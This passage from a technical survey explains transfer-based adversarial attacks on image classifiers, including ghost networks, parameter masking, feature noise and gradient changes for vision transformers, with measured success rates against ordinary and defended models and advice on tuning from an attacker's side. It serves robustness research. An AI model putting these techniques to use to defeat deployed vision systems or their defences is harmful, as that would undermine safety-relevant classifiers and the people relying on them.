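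The evidence for SGM is its measured success rates rather than this result, which Wang, Mo and colleagues themselves present as one explanation for a specific setting. The result covers one block, while SGM's effect in a deep network comes from multiplying the decay across many blocks. It doesn't determine which $\gamma$ to use or explain why ResNets need a lower one than DenseNets. A higher AAI implies better transfer only if the low-density hypothesis is correct.

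## Ghost networks: randomly perturbing one trained surrogate

Unlike SGM, LinBP and BPA, which change only the surrogate's gradients, ghost networks also randomly change its predictions. The idea comes from ensemble attacks, in which the attacker crafts one example against several models so that it depends less on any one model's peculiarities. These examples transfer better than those crafted against a single surrogate, but the attack requires training several models and running all of them at every step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, observe that entries to attack competitions generally combined ten networks at most.

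Li, Bai and colleagues get the extra models from a single trained one. A ghost network is the surrogate with small random changes to the signals that pass between its layers. The attacker never trains or stores the ghost networks. Li, Bai and colleagues call the changes erosion, and the erosion magnitude $\Lambda$ sets their strength.

### Two kinds of erosion

For networks without skip connections, the method uses dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. If $z_l$ is the input to block $l$ and $f_l$ is the block itself, dropout erosion replaces $f_l(z_l)$ with

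$$f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l \odot z_l}{1-\Lambda}\right)$$

Each entry of $r_l$ is 1 with probability $1-\Lambda$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by $1-\Lambda$ keeps the average input to the block unchanged. At $\Lambda = 0.012$, for example, each activation has a 1.2% chance of being set to zero, and the rest are scaled up by about 1.2%. The same $r_l$ appears in the gradient, so no gradient flows back through a dropped activation.

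Some networks already contain dropout layers, which software normally switches off after training. Li, Bai and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that switching them back on did not help transfer. They therefore apply dropout before every block.

For residual networks, the method leaves the modules alone and rescales the skip connections:

$$z_{l+1} = \lambda_l z_l + F_l(z_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

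where $F_l$ is the residual module and $U$ is the uniform distribution. The block's derivative becomes $\lambda_l + J_l$, with $J_l$ the derivative of the module. SGM uses $1 + \gamma J_l$ instead. Apart from a common factor, $\lambda_l + J_l$ equals $1 + J_l/\lambda_l$, so skip erosion acts like an SGM whose decay factor varies randomly from block to block. At $\Lambda = 0.22$ that factor lies between 0.82 and 1.28. This is far milder than the fixed 0.2 that suits ResNet-50 in SGM, and it hardly favours the skip connections on average. Skip erosion also changes the forward pass, so the $J_l$ themselves differ from one ghost to the next.

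### Why deeper networks need weaker erosion

A signal that travels only along skip connections picks up the factor $\lambda_l$ of every block it passes. The factors are independent and each has mean 1, so their product also has mean 1. Each has variance $\Lambda^2/3$, so over $n$ blocks the product has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\Lambda^2}{3}\right)^{n} - 1}$$

Here is the result for the values of $\Lambda$ that Li, Bai and colleagues used:

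| Surrogate | Residual blocks | $\Lambda$ | Standard deviation of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

If ResNet-152 used ResNet-50's value of 0.22, the standard deviation would be 1.11, and the skip path would often carry a small fraction or a large multiple of its normal signal.

Li, Bai and colleagues did not use this formula to set the values. They chose the $\Lambda$ at which accuracy on ImageNet's validation set had fallen by roughly 10%. The three ResNets reached this limit at nearly the same spread, which suggests that accuracy depends more on the accumulated disturbance than on the disturbance in any one block. The rule is convenient for an attacker because it requires only labelled images, without access to the target model.

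Dropout erosion uses much smaller values, 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4, but they are not on the same scale as the skip erosion values. Dropout at 0.012 multiplies each activation by a random factor with standard deviation 0.11, close to the 0.13 for skip erosion at 0.22. Inception-v4 tolerated twice as much dropout as Inception-v3 despite being deeper, so depth is not the only thing that matters.

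### A new network at every step

A standard ensemble attack runs all its models at each step and averages their outputs or losses before computing the gradient. With a hundred ghosts this would cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary attack. Li, Bai and colleagues spread the ensemble over the steps instead, and call the result a longitudinal ensemble:

1. Draw fresh random values for every block, which defines one ghost network.
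2. Run the current image through that ghost and compute the true gradient of its loss.
3. Take one ordinary I-FGSM or MI-FGSM step and clip the image to the budget.
4. Discard the random values and return to the first step.

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so the attack takes the same compute as an ordinary one. A ten-step attack runs the image through ten different ghost networks. With momentum, the accumulated vector also combines gradients from different ghosts.

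The main experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine test models classified correctly, a budget of 8 out of 255, and ten steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the averages cover five ordinarily trained targets and three adversarially trained ones:

| Networks attacked | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 29.4% | 1 |
| One ghost, the same at every step | 8.4% | 17.4% | 1 |
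| Ten ghosts, one per step | 23.4% | 39.4% | 1 |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 28.8% | 44.5% | 10 |
| One hundred ghosts, ten new ones per step | 35.9% | 50.6% | 10 |

A single ghost is about half as good a surrogate as the original, because erosion damages the network. Erosion helps only when the attack uses many ghosts.

### What averaging and resampling each contribute

Four of those rows form a two-by-two comparison, here for I-FGSM:

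| | One ghost per step | Ten ghosts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Same ghosts throughout | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| New ghosts at every step | 23.4% | 35.9% |

Averaging ten ghosts within a step adds 20.4 points when the ghosts stay fixed between steps and 12.5 when they change. Changing the ghosts adds 15.0 points without averaging and 7.1 with it. The gains overlap, presumably because both methods stop the perturbation from depending on one set of random values. But changing the ghosts adds no computation, while averaging multiplies it by ten. With ten ghosts in total, using all of them at every step gains only 5.4 points over using them one at a time.

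On Inception-v3 the pattern is similar, but the gains for I-FGSM are small. I-FGSM rose from 5.3% to 6.3% with ten ghosts, whether used in sequence or all at once, and to 12.3% with a hundred. The ResNet-152 result is out of line with the rest. Going from ten fixed ghosts to a hundred changing ones raised I-FGSM from 25.6% to 60.1% on ResNet-152, but only from 29.9% to 35.9% on the closely related ResNet-101. Li, Bai and colleagues do not explain the larger jump, and it is safer not to rely on it.

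The experiments don't show whether the randomness has to be inside the network. They lack a comparison with an attack that averages the original surrogate's gradient over ten randomly resized or noisy copies of the image, which would take the same amount of computation as ten ghosts per step.

### Ghosts against separately trained models

An ensemble helps only if its members differ. Li, Bai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the class probabilities $X$ and $Y$ that two networks give for the same image:

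$$\mathrm{JSD}(X \,\Vert\, Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(X \,\Vert\, Z) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Y \,\Vert\, Z), \qquad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(X+Y)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They trained three ResNet-50s independently and used skip erosion to make three ghosts from one of them. Averaged over the validation set, the ghosts differed from each other about as much as the separately trained networks did, or more.

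This result is limited evidence of useful diversity, because random damage makes outputs differ even if it adds nothing useful. A stronger $\Lambda$ would raise the divergence further while ruining the networks. The divergence is also measured on outputs rather than on gradients, which the attack uses. Ghost networks trail most other ensemble attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who attribute this to too little diversity among the members.

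A direct test of transfer is more convincing. Li, Bai and colleagues attacked the three separately trained ResNet-50s together and compared the result with ghosts. These averages cover all nine models, including ResNet-50 itself, so they are higher than the earlier ones:

| Networks attacked | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 25.5% | 37.2% | 1 |
| Three trained networks | 33.6% | 46.8% | 3 |
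| Three fixed ghosts of one network | 28.9% | 37.2% | 3 |
| One fixed ghost of each of three networks | 26.3% | 40.8% | 3 |
| Thirty ghosts of one network, three new ones per step | 38.3% | 52.5% | 3 |
| Thirty ghosts of three networks, three new ones per step | 41.1% | 54.3% | 3 |

Three fixed ghosts work less well than three trained networks. Thirty changing ghosts of one network outperform the three trained networks by about five points, with the same amount of attack computation and no need to train two more networks. Once the attacker uses changing ghosts, the two extra trained networks add only two or three points, so training the same architecture again isn't worth the effort, at least under these attacks. However, this comparison added no randomness to the trained networks, which may explain some of the ghosts' advantage.

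Ghost networks can supplement an ensemble of networks with different architectures. Li, Bai and colleagues attacked five of six ordinary models together and tested the sixth. With momentum, erosion raised the success rate from 79.3% to 87.1% when ResNet-50 was the held-out model, and from 66.6% to 79.2% when it was Inception-v4. When they attacked all six and tested three adversarially trained models, the gains were between 4.6 and 9.6 points.

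### The competition rerun

Dong and colleagues won the attack track of the 2017 NeurIPS contest between attacks and defences by running MI-FGSM on eight models, four of them adversarially trained. Li, Bai and colleagues reran that attack with and without ghost networks on 5,000 images, using ten steps and a perturbation limit drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Ghost networks raised the average success rate against the top three defences, which the attack had no access to, from 33.57% to 39.59%.

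The gain varied by defence. The success rate rose from 43.2% to 52.3% against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, and from 43.9% to 51.7% against the third-placed entry. Against the winning defence, which removes noise from the image before classification, it rose only from 13.6% to 14.8%. The ghost networks added almost no computation, but across the three defences the attack still failed more often than it succeeded.

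### Other ways to perturb a trained surrogate

Later methods also disturb the inside of a trained surrogate, but they change different things:

| Method | Change | Where | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout erosion | Sets a share $\Lambda$ of activations to zero | Every block | Yes |
| Skip erosion | Rescales skip connections | Every residual block | Yes |
| MUP | Sets the least important weights to zero | Whole network | No |
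| DHF | Mixes in features of the clean image, averages some out | Last five-sixths of the layers | Yes |
| FAUG | Adds noise to the features | One layer | Yes |

Other attacks draw whole sets of trained weights instead, which requires fine-tuning.

### Masking unimportant parameters

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, argue that the attacker should choose what to remove. Large networks contain many weights that contribute little to a prediction, and a perturbation that exploits them has no reason to work on another model. Their method, MUP, scores each weight $\theta_i$ by how much the loss would change if it were zero. Testing every weight separately would take millions of forward passes, so MUP uses a first-order approximation:

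$$V_i = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\, \theta_i \right|$$

One backward pass gives all the scores. MUP then sets the lowest-scoring 15% to 30% of weights to zero and computes the image's gradient using the remaining weights. It repeats this at every step because the scores depend on the current image. A basic step therefore needs two backward passes, compared with one for a ghost network.

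The choice of which weights to remove affects transfer. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the weights with the smallest absolute values, a common way to compress networks, transfer did not improve. The best share to remove depended on the surrogate but hardly on the target, as with SGM's decay factor. *Enhancing Transferable Targeted Attacks via Random Parameter Pruning*, or *RaPA* (2025), masked the most important weights of a ResNet-50 in a targeted attack. Masking 1% of them cut the average success rate from 42.0% to 0.2%.

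Yang and colleagues also ran ghost networks as a rival to MUP, at a budget of 16. They combined both with MI-FGSM and with two stronger attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image. One uses five copies with progressively reduced pixel values, and the other is Huang and Kong's method with 20 dimmed and noisy copies. These are averages with Inception-v4 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Targets | Unchanged surrogate | Ghost networks | MUP |
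|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Two ordinary | 57.1% | 69.3% | 71.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Six defended | 12.7% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Five scaled copies | Two ordinary | 79.7% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Five scaled copies | Six defended | 34.3% | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| Huang and Kong | Two ordinary | 87.8% | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| Huang and Kong | Six defended | 52.6% | 35.7% | 57.3% |

With plain momentum, random and selective removal work about equally well. With the stronger attacks, MUP still helps, but ghost networks lower attack success by 14 to 17 points on the defended targets. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for selecting weights by importance. But the two methods differ both in whether they remove weights or activations and in whether the removal is random, so the table cannot show which difference is responsible.

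### Diversifying high-level features

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same loss on defended targets when they tested their own method, DHF, in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*.

DHF makes two changes at each affected layer. First it mixes the features of the current adversarial image with those of the clean one:

$$z_l^{*} = (1-\eta)\, z_l^{adv} + \eta\, z_l^{clean}, \qquad \eta \sim U(0,\, 0.2)$$

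Equivalently, $z_l^{*} = z_l^{clean} + (1-\eta)(z_l^{adv} - z_l^{clean})$, so each layer removes up to a fifth of the perturbation's effect, and the attack must find a perturbation that succeeds despite this loss. Second, DHF replaces a random 10% of the features with their mean, which disturbs the network less abruptly than setting them to zero.

DHF perturbs later layers because they tolerate interference. ResNet-101 still classified 60% of images correctly after Wang, Zhang and colleagues masked half of the features in the last sixth of its layers. DHF transferred best when it perturbed all but the first sixth of the layers, so in practice it is close to perturbing the whole network, which Li, Bai and colleagues insist on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present their finding as a disagreement with that approach.

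The table gives averages over three surrogates: ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Method | MI-FGSM, nine ordinary models | Input diversity, eight defences |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged surrogate | 45.2% | 43.1% |
| SGM | 55.5% | 50.9% |
| Ghost networks | 57.7% | 33.5% |
| DHF | 61.1% | 56.2% |

Of the older methods, ghost networks work best against ordinary models and worst against defences. The two columns use different attacks, but this doesn't explain the difference, because ghost networks also improved transfer to every ordinary model when combined with input diversity. The eight defences include the top three from the 2017 contest, and against those three, ghost networks lowered the average success rate from 49.8% to 31.8%. In the earlier rerun by Li, Bai and colleagues, ghost networks helped against the same three.

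The most obvious difference is that half of the surrogates in the rerun were adversarially trained. Their gradients may have kept the perturbation effective against defences while the ghosts added variety. Another possibility is that random erosion leaves fine-grained noise in the perturbation, which ordinary networks respond to and defences remove. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Overfitting to the surrogate cannot be the only cause, because the ghosts improved transfer to other ordinary networks in the same experiments.

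### Adding noise to one layer

The simplest of these methods is the feature augmentation attack (FAUG), from *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the features at a single layer and draws new noise at every step. Addition has a derivative of 1, so the noise does not block or rescale any gradient at that layer. It affects the gradient only through the later layers, for example by switching some of their ReLUs on or off.

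With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps, FAUG raised MI-FGSM's average success rate over seven ordinary targets from 55.6% to 61.6%. Input diversity, which randomizes the image instead, reached 54.7%. This is some evidence that randomness inside the network helps more than randomness in the image, although other image transformations may do better than input diversity. Against seven defences, FAUG raised the average from 56.9% to 59.0%, so adding noise to the features does not necessarily cause the losses seen with ghost networks.

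Normal and uniform noise performed similarly, but dropout did worse. At the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50, normal noise gave 61.9%, uniform noise 61.2% and dropout 56.2%, barely above the attack without any perturbation. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested dropout only at a rate of 0.3 and in one layer at a time, so their results provide little evidence about light dropout throughout the network.

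FAUG adds much less to attacks that already average over several gradients, about two points across the combinations tested. It is also sensitive to its settings. Adding noise after ResNet-50's max-pooling layer gave a success rate of 46.6%, nine points below the unmodified attack. On Visformer-S, a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, the success rate ranged from 37.0% to 74.2% depending on the layer. Wang, Yao and colleagues appear to have chosen the layer and noise strength using the same targets they report, which an attacker could not do. But FAUG works well with real ensembles. When four convolutional networks were attacked together, it raised the average success rate against four transformer-based models from 62.3% to 73.9%.

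## Changing gradient flow in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually have no ReLU or max-pooling layers, so there is nothing for LinBP and BPA to modify. But they have a skip connection around every module, which makes SGM easy to apply. They also have attention, which most convolutional networks lack, and several newer methods change how the gradient flows back through it.

### The transformer block

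ViT-B, a common surrogate, cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It adds one more token, whose final value determines the predicted class. Twelve blocks then process the tokens. Each block has an attention module, which combines information across tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

The attention module computes a query, a key and a value from each token. With these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $D$ as the length of a query, its output is

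$$A V, \qquad A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

Row $i$ of $A$ contains the attention weights of token $i$, which sum to 1 and determine how much each token's value contributes to token $i$'s output. A module runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

### SGM on transformers

Let $J_a$ be the derivative of the attention module and $J_m$ that of the MLP. SGM multiplies both by its decay factor $\gamma$, so the derivative of one block becomes

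$$(1+\gamma J_m)(1+\gamma J_a) = 1 + \gamma J_a + \gamma J_m + \gamma^2 J_m J_a$$

The four paths through the block have weights 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma^2$. With 24 modules, ViT-B has $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million.

The gains are modest. Wang, Mo and colleagues used ten-step PGD on ViT-B with a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.6$:

| Target | Type | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
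| VGG16 | Convolutional | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Inception-v4 | Convolutional | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| TNT-S | Transformer | 26.0% | 32.6% |
| ConViT-B | Transformer | 17.1% | 22.7% |
| Visformer-S | Hybrid | 7.3% | 10.5% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same decay added 13 points on VGG19, compared with 4 here. On ViT-B, SGM helped more when combined with an attack that transforms each part of the image differently, adding 6 to 11 points on every target.

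The benefit for convolutional targets is less certain. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) added SGM to MI-FGSM with ViT-B as the surrogate. The average success rate rose from 49.9% to 58.9% on seven other transformers but fell from 29.0% to 27.8% on four convolutional networks. When the surrogate was PiT-B, a transformer with pooling layers, SGM improved success against both groups.

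SGM also works on models without attention, such as MLP-Mixer, which replaces each attention module with another MLP but keeps the skip connections. With MLP-Mixer as the surrogate, SGM raised the success rate of the input diversity attack by 10.4 points against ConViT-B and 7.3 points against VGG16. Wang, Mo and colleagues have also extended SGM to language models.

### Blocking the gradient through attention weights

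SGM treats the attention module as a single unit, but the image affects the module's output in two ways. It changes the values, and it changes the weights with which tokens combine them. Suppose that a token gives weight $a$ to value $v_1$ and $1-a$ to value $v_2$. A small change in the image then changes the output by

$$a\,\Delta v_1 + (1-a)\,\Delta v_2 + (v_1 - v_2)\,\Delta a$$

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Pay No Attention (PNA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. This removes the gradient through the attention weights, while the gradient through the values still flows between tokens.

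Wei and colleagues argue that attention weights are highly specific to one model. They also cite earlier evidence that perturbations transfer worse when their effect depends on interactions between patches, and PNA reduces these interactions. To test the idea, they divided ViT-B's twelve attention modules into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of blocking or keeping each group's attention gradient. Transfer was worst when they kept all three groups' gradients and best when they blocked all three.

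Their full attack has two further parts. PatchOut updates the perturbation on a random subset of patches at each step, and an extra loss term rewards a larger total perturbation within the per-pixel budget. These are average success rates for I-FGSM with ViT-B as the surrogate:

| Added to I-FGSM | Transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
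| Nothing | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Larger perturbation | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

PNA helps most, but its gain on transformers may be 12.6 points instead of 15.5, because the paper also gives the first baseline as 29.9%. On convolutional networks, enlarging the perturbation does almost as well as PNA. A fair test of a new gradient should therefore check whether it also produces larger perturbations.

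### Removing extreme token gradients

Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), the method of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, keeps part of the attention gradient. They argue that tokens with extreme gradients reflect features peculiar to the surrogate, and that these make the gradient vary too much inside the network. TGR makes three changes to the backward pass in every block:

1. It multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention weights and the MLP, and by 0.75 at the layer that computes queries, keys and values.
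2. In that layer and in the MLP, it finds the tokens with the largest and smallest gradients in each channel and sets those gradients to zero.
3. In each head's matrix of attention weights, it finds the largest and smallest gradients and sets their entire rows and columns to zero.

The scaling alone resembles a mixture of SGM and PNA. It shrinks the gradient through the values to 75% and the gradient through the attention weights, where both factors apply, to about 19%. The skip connections keep their full weight.

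Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied TGR to one part of ViT-B at a time, using MI-FGSM. The averages for transformers include ViT-B itself, which the attack fools almost every time.

| Part changed | Eight transformers | Four convolutional networks | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 29.0% | 19.5% |
| Attention weights | 67.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Queries, keys and values | 64.1% | 33.7% | 23.1% |
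| MLP | 57.3% | 30.0% | 19.9% |
| All three | 73.6% | 42.7% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the attention module. Cutting the MLP's gradient to a quarter adds only about one point on its own, so the gain depends on which residual module's gradient is reduced.

It is less clear that extreme values are the problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that TGR lowered the average variance of ViT-B's internal gradients from 38.7 to 4.4, but multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16 even if the extremes remain. In a more informative test, they varied the number of extreme tokens removed. Transfer improved when they removed one at each end of the range instead of none, and got worse once they removed more than three. Removing a few extremes therefore seems to help beyond the effect of scaling alone.

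Variance tuning achieves much of the gain on convolutional targets without changing the transformer's internal gradients. It corrects the image gradient using gradients at nearby points, which requires extra gradient computations at every step. It averaged 41.3% on the four convolutional networks, almost as high as TGR's 42.7%. On the seven other transformers, TGR was clearly better, at 69.8% against 62.4%.

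TGR also works on a convolutional surrogate. With a ResNet-152 variant, it raised MI-FGSM's success against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 50.8% to 67.6%.

### Adding paths and adjusting the scale

Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) adds gradient paths instead of removing gradients. In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first scaled down the gradient of one component at a time and found that the skip connections' gradient influenced transfer most. VDC therefore adds connections, used only in the backward pass, that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs directly to earlier blocks. These connections resemble those of a DenseNet, the kind of network on which SGM achieved its best transfer.

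The VDC paper reports improving on the best earlier methods by 8.2% for transfer between transformers and by 7.2% for transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. But in the rerun by Wang, Mo and colleagues, VDC did worse than TGR on all ten targets. With ViT-B as the surrogate, VDC averaged a 15.2% success rate, compared with 19.2% for TGR and 15.6% for PGD with SGM. Adding SGM raised VDC to 17.5% and TGR to 21.0%. On these results, an attacker has little reason to choose VDC over the simpler SGM, though the low success rates suggest that the rerun used a weaker base attack than the TGR experiments did.

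Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), by Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, softens TGR. A token with a large gradient may represent an important part of the image, so setting its gradient to zero may discard useful information. ATT shrinks these gradients instead, by an amount that depends on how the variance changes between layers. If $g_l$ is an extreme token gradient in layer $l$ and $\Phi_l$ is the variance of that layer's token gradients, ATT replaces $g_l$ with

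$$g_l\left(\rho + \lambda\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\Phi_l}{\Phi_{l+1}}}\right)\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a basic shrinking factor between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Take $\rho = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ as an illustration. If the variance is four times as high as in the next deeper layer, ATT multiplies the gradient by 0.4. If it is a quarter as high, the factor is 0.55. The adjustment counteracts a pattern that the TGR experiments found in ViT-B, where the variance grew from 7.5 in the deepest third of the network to 70.9 in the shallowest.

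ATT also blocks the gradient through the attention weights, as PNA does in every layer, but only in the deeper layers. The third part of ATT leaves random patches out of the perturbation. It tends to keep patches that matter to the classification, and leaves out more patches as the attack proceeds.

Ming and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 4.9% on transformers and 12.8% on convolutional networks. These figures are for the whole attack, which also leaves out patches, so they overstate the effect of the rescaling alone. Leaving out patches diversifies the input rather than changing the gradient inside the network.

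### Changing the forward pass

Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) combines two modifications to what the surrogate computes (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*).

Attention Map Diversification (AMD) multiplies the attention weights by random factors and applies a second softmax:

$$A' = \operatorname{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U[1-d,\, 1+d]$$

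For ViT-B, $d$ is 25, so the factors range from −24 to 26. This change replaces much of the original attention map, although Ren and colleagues describe it as moderate compared with dropping the map. If a token spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005, the products lie between about −0.12 and 0.13, and the second softmax makes the weights nearly equal again. If the token instead gives half of its attention to one other token, that product can lie anywhere from −12 to 13, and the random factor largely determines whether the other token receives almost all of the attention or almost none.

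Ren and colleagues argue that AMD also weakens the gradient through the attention weights, because the derivative of softmax vanishes when its outputs approach 0 or 1. This can explain only part of the improvement. When they used PNA to block that gradient completely in the same five blocks, the average success rate rose from 50.9% to 60.6%, whereas AMD reached 80.3%.

The second modification, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), applies momentum to the output $E_t$ of every attention module and MLP at step $t$ of the attack:

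$$\hat{E}_t = \eta\,\hat{E}_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

MTE is meant to stabilise the surrogate's internal features from one step to the next. For ViT-B, $\eta = 0.3$ and $s = 0.8$. The stored features from earlier steps act as constants when the attacker computes the current gradient, so the gradient through $E_t$ is multiplied by $s$. If the averaging happens before the skip connection rejoins, MTE includes a mild form of SGM with $\gamma = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues did not test how much of MTE's benefit comes from this decay.

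These are average success rates with ViT-B as the surrogate and MI-FGSM as the base attack. *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GNS, which refines TGR by normalising and rescaling the gradients.

| Method | Six transformers | Six convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| Dropout of attention maps | 55.8% | 58.9% |
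| PNA with PatchOut | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| TGR | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| GNS | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| AMD only | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| MTE only | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| FPR (AMD and MTE) | 84.7% | 83.8% |

Either modification alone roughly matches or beats the methods that change only the backward pass. But AMD depends heavily on the choice of blocks. In ViT-B it modifies blocks 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11. When applied to all twelve, it reached only 34.1% on transformers and 47.0% on convolutional networks, below plain MI-FGSM. When Ren and colleagues chose five blocks at random, FPR as a whole fell to 67.7% and 70.7%, below TGR and below MTE alone. On DeiT-B, a transformer trained differently, choosing blocks at random lowered the results by only about three points.

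Ren and colleagues recommend starting with every third to fifth block and then trying neighbouring ones. An attacker would have to test these choices on other models they have. If they have no other models, MTE alone is probably the safer choice on ViT-B because it applies to every block.

### Randomising redundant parts

Transformers often keep working when some of their attention weights, heads or neurons are missing. LL2S, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, uses this spare capacity to vary the surrogate during an attack. It draws on several operations:

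- It sets a random share of the attention scores to zero before the softmax. As the formula stands, this doesn't remove the corresponding tokens, because softmax still gives a score of zero some weight.
- It shuffles the attention maps among heads, so that a head combines its own values using another head's weights.
- It adds tokens from the clean image to each block, much as DHF mixes clean features into a convolutional network.
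- It runs several copies of an MLP with different random neurons missing, and averages their outputs.
- It learns extra tokens that make the surrogate more robust before the attack, which is cheaper than adversarial training of the whole model.

A learned policy then selects which operations to apply in each block.

Liu and colleagues tested several of these operations separately with MI-FGSM on a ViT surrogate. As they zeroed a larger share of attention scores, transfer rose and then fell, and the best share depended on the target. Success against the surrogate stayed high up to a share of about 0.4. Clean tokens worked best at ratios of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Shuffling more heads in more layers generally helped, but shuffling every head in half of the layers could reduce transfer.

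The idea is similar to the erosion behind ghost networks, since both methods use random variants of one trained model to average out its peculiarities. LL2S changes the model far more, with its best results coming from removing 30% of the neurons in an MLP, while dropout erosion removes about 1% of activations before every block of an Inception network. Transformers may still work with so many neurons missing because they were trained with dropout. Averaging over more copies of the MLP improved transfer, up to five copies, the most tested. Ghost networks also benefited from averaging, but they repeat the whole network, while LL2S repeats only the MLPs.

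### Transfer to convolutional networks

Methods built for transformers could plausibly help only against other transformers, because convolutional networks have no attention weights to share. The results do not support this. TGR improved the average success of MI-FGSM against both kinds of target from all four surrogates that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested:

| Surrogate | Other transformers: MI-FGSM | Other transformers: TGR | Convolutional networks: MI-FGSM | Convolutional networks: TGR |
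|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.9% | 69.8% | 29.0% | 42.7% |
| PiT-B | 36.7% | 78.7% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| CaiT-S | 70.1% | 84.8% | 43.7% | 54.0% |
| Visformer-S | 42.5% | 62.7% | 40.8% | 62.2% |

Adversarial examples from three of the surrogates still transfer better to transformers than to convolutional networks, but the gains on convolutional networks are also large. Those from the hybrid Visformer-S transfer almost equally well to both groups. With ViT-B as the surrogate, FPR improves transfer to each group by 33 to 34 points. One explanation is that these methods suppress what is specific to the surrogate's attention, so the perturbation relies more on image features used by both kinds of network.

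Success rates also depend on which convolutional networks are targeted. TGR with ViT-B as the surrogate averaged 42.7% against the Inception-type networks and ResNet-152 in the TGR paper, but 76.2% against the six networks in the FPR experiments, which include ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNet. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between transformers and convolutional networks within either paper.

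Transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers can be harder than the reverse. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM raised PGD's success rate against ConViT-B only from 2.8% to 7.9%, although SGM reached 23.9% against TNT-S.

Adversarially trained convolutional networks resist these methods much better than those with other defences do. With ViT-B as the surrogate, FPR raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 29.8% to 61.4% against a defence that removes noise from the image, but only from 43.9% to 50.7% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

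## Crafting examples on adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarially trained networks, discussed so far mainly as the hardest targets to fool, can also serve as surrogates. Using one can greatly improve transfer, but the benefit depends on how robust the surrogate is, how large a perturbation the attacker may use, and whether the target is also robust.

### The training budget and the attack budget

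Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

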